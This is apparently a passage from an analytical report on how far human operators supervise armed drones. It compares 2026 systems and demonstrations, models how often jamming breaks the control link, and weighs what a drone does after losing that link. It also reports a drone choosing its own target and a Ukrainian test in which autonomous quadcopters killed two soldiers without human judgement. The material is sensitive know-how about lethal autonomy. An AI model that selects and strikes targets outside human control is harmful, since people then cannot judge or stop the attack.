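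Suppose each strike needs five minutes of the pilot's attention. If all five bombers arrive together, the last has to wait 20 minutes, draining its battery over enemy territory, but none has to wait if they arrive five minutes apart. The pilot makes the bombing runs one after another, so a good timetable could serve much of the same purpose as the hold rule in MAUVE. It isn't clear how Lasar's Group handles delays, or whether a bomber circles, returns or does something else if the pilot never connects.

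LB.ua (2026) reported that this combat unit's pilots had destroyed equipment worth $14 billion by April 2026. That total covers all the unit's work, so it doesn't measure how well one pilot manages five bombers.

In another Ukrainian system, the pilot only turns the camera. Sine Engineering's modules let a small Mavic drone fly to an observation point, work there for 30 to 40 minutes and return. This is close to a timed hold, but for reconnaissance. The company's chief executive has said that reconnaissance accounts for 70% to 80% of the need for autonomy, according to Euromaidan Press.

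*Stronger together* reports that in a small swarm from another company, Swarmer, the operator uses a scout drone to find a target, which two bombers then attack automatically. One human decision covers both bombers, which saves work but also means that one mistake could send both to the wrong place.

Automation doesn't always reduce the number of people needed. An officer in a Ukrainian drone brigade warned that launching interceptor drones automatically from ground robots creates technical problems and requires more people, Euromaidan Press reported.

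### What the 2026 demonstrations showed

The Pentagon's $100 million prize is for software called the Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator. The Defense Innovation Unit's *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge* (2026) describes a contest in which companies must succeed in each round to reach the next. Commanders would specify the effect they want, limits, timing and priorities, and the software would turn these into instructions for the machines.

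In November, the Pentagon announced progress on software that would let one operator command a mixed fleet of uncrewed vehicles, according to a statement quoted by the Russian state outlet Sputnik in *Pentagon Announces Development of Software to Control Drone Swarms* (2026). The results will come only when the programme ends, so the software is still in development.

Commanding by effect also makes it less clear who selects the targets. If a commander tells the software to clear the air defences from a valley by noon, the operator could approve each vehicle to be struck, or the software could choose them. The announcement doesn't specify which, though this matters more than the number of vehicles.

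Shield AI, an American company, tested its Hivemind software in Oklahoma with two kinds of drone. A V-BAT, which can circle for hours, stayed high and relayed signals between the ground station and fast Hornet strike drones. Hivemind started with a general plan, then changed routes and reassigned targets between drones without human intervention, according to InternetUA's *ШІ вперше керував бойовими дронами у системі рою* (2026), a Ukrainian news report based on other media. The report doesn't describe a weapon release.

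The Israeli company Aeronautics says it has shown one operator controlling several drones, according to Aviation Week's *Aeronautics Demos Single-User Multi-UAV Operations*. The drones were Orbiters flown from a single ground station, and Defence Blog's *Israel’s Aeronautics solves the operator shortage problem* reports that this reduced handovers of control. Fewer handovers could help with one of the Predator programme's problems, but the demonstration doesn't show how many attacks one operator could judge.

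A Swedish drone picked its own target and bombed it, relying on a map that a person had drawn, as Amir (2026) reported in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*.

The table compares the main systems.

| System and stage | Drones per person | Who selects the target | Who releases the weapon | If no command comes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-Predator console: used in combat, never standard | Up to 4 per pilot | People | The pilot | Aircraft on standby keep orbiting |
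| Retargetable Tomahawk: fielded | Several | People | People, by launching it | It normally strikes its assigned target |
| Lasar's Group bombers: used by a combat unit | Up to 5 | Apparently people | Apparently the pilot | Unclear |
| Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator: in development | A mixed group | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Shield AI's team: tested | A mixed group | Software can reassign targets | Unclear | The drones continue their mission |
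| Aeronautics' Orbiters: demonstrated | Several | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Swedish drone: demonstrated | Unclear | The drone | Apparently the drone | Unclear |

Fielding lags well behind demonstrations. Pentagon leaders wrote in a July 2026 memorandum, *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems*, that the United States had been "slow to field" uncrewed systems at scale. At a British demonstration that Janes reported the same month, a company representative still described one operator supervising many drones as an ambition.

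### Why jamming undermines the hold rule

If a drone loses contact with its operator, waiting is useful only if the link is likely to return in time. Gosselin-Malo (2025) reports in *Of fiber-optics and FPVs* that operators in Ukraine face an "intense cat-and-mouse game" over jammed frequencies and try to exploit momentary weaknesses.

Suppose interruptions last ten minutes on average, some much shorter and some much longer (an exponential distribution). A MAUVE drone that arrives during one has 46 seconds before the latest safe moment to start arming, and the chance that the link returns by then is about 7%. If interruptions average one minute, the chance is 54%. A drone that can circle for 20 minutes over a target with no deadline has an 86% chance of regaining contact even when interruptions average ten minutes. Holding through jamming can therefore make sense when the drone has time to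 wait, but rarely when the firing window is short.

A drone and its ground station exchange regular signals, so the drone can usually detect whether the link has failed or the operator just hasn't responded. A designer can set a different default for each case. A short hold gives a busy operator time to finish, but if the link has failed, waiting longer doesn't help until something restores it.

Partial failures are harder to handle because commands may still reach the drone when its video doesn't reach the operator, who could then fire without seeing the target. A design that requires human judgement should block firing in that case, unless the operator has another current view of the target.

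Engineers can also try to keep the control link working. A relay such as Shield AI's V-BAT gives commands another path, although losing the relay could cut off several strike drones at once. Some Ukrainian drones trail a fibre-optic cable, which radio jamming cannot interrupt, but the cable limits their range and can snag or break.

In its 2009 plan, the Air Force accepted that communications can never be completely guaranteed, but it also expected people to be able to override autonomous aircraft instantly. An override that depends on a communications link stops working when the link fails, so people have to decide beforehand what the drone should do in that situation.

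### What a drone can do after losing its link

A Predator that loses its link flies a route loaded in advance, usually towards a place where a crew can regain contact or land it. Small one-way drones may not be able to return, so their designers have fewer choices. The main options involve different risks:

| Default after losing the link | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Circle near the target | The attack can resume quickly if contact returns | The drone uses fuel in a dangerous place, perhaps for nothing |
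| Fly to a safer place and wait | The drone may regain contact | It may miss the target |
| Return to base | People get the drone back and know where it is going | An enemy can stop the attack by jamming |
| Strike a target approved in advance | Jamming alone doesn't stop the attack | An order to spare the target cannot arrive |
| Find a target in an approved area | The drone can attack targets nobody had located | Software decides what counts as a target |

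The first three keep the weapon unused. A cautious design could combine them by having the drone hold briefly, move to a safer waiting point, and then return while it has enough fuel. Carrying on without the link is usually less troubling for reconnaissance, because the drone can gather images and deliver them later. The Ukrainian company DevDroid lets its ground robots cross short stretches without a link before the operator resumes control, according to Euromaidan Press.

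Designers can set different defaults for different parts of a mission. The Air Force's 2009 plan proposed that commanders set the level of autonomy by type of mission and sometimes by phase. For example, a drone could be allowed to navigate all day without a link but need a working link for every weapon release.

### Approval given in advance

A person who approves a target before the link fails remains responsible for choosing it. But the approval becomes less reliable over time, because the target may move, civilians may arrive or commanders may change their minds.

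The earlier comparison of defaults shows how quickly this can matter. Suppose a target is valid at the last contact, and in each following minute there is a 1% chance that something makes it wrong to strike. After *t* minutes, the chance that nobody should hit it is

*p* = 1 − 0.99^*t*.

| Minutes since last contact | Chance that nobody should hit the target | Striking is the better default only if a wrong strike is less than |
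|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5% | 19 times as bad as a missed target |
| 15 | 14% | 6 times as bad |
| 30 | 26% | 3 times as bad |
| 60 | 45% | 1.2 times as bad |

The 1% is only an illustration, since it would be too high for an isolated radar and too low for a vehicle on a busy street. Either way, approval to strike without a link should expire, and the drone can enforce the deadline with its own clock. Approval can also be limited to a set area if the drone's navigation is reliable enough to check that it is still inside.

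Software decides more when a person approves an area. The person draws a boundary or names a place, and the drone decides what to attack inside it. The Swedish drone's map presumably confined its search, but the drone would still have to distinguish an enemy vehicle from an ambulance that entered the area later. A drone that selects targets this way would be autonomous under the US directive's definitions, even though a person chose the area.

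Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) reports an extreme example, a test near Bakhmut that became public in June 2026. About two years earlier, according to a Ukrainian manufacturer, ten quadcopters flew towards the front with instructions to destroy everything they encountered, and two Russian soldiers died. People had approved the place and the mission, but nobody judged whether the two soldiers were lawful targets at that moment, and one of them could have been wounded or surrendering. It was a one-off test, and Ukraine's current rules prohibit fully autonomous targeting at the final stage.

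Attacks without a link may also leave few operator logs or video recordings, which makes it difficult to check whether they followed the laws of war (Small Wars Journal, 2026). A drone that returns can bring its recordings back, but a one-way drone usually destroys them on impact, and jamming can stop it from sending them first.
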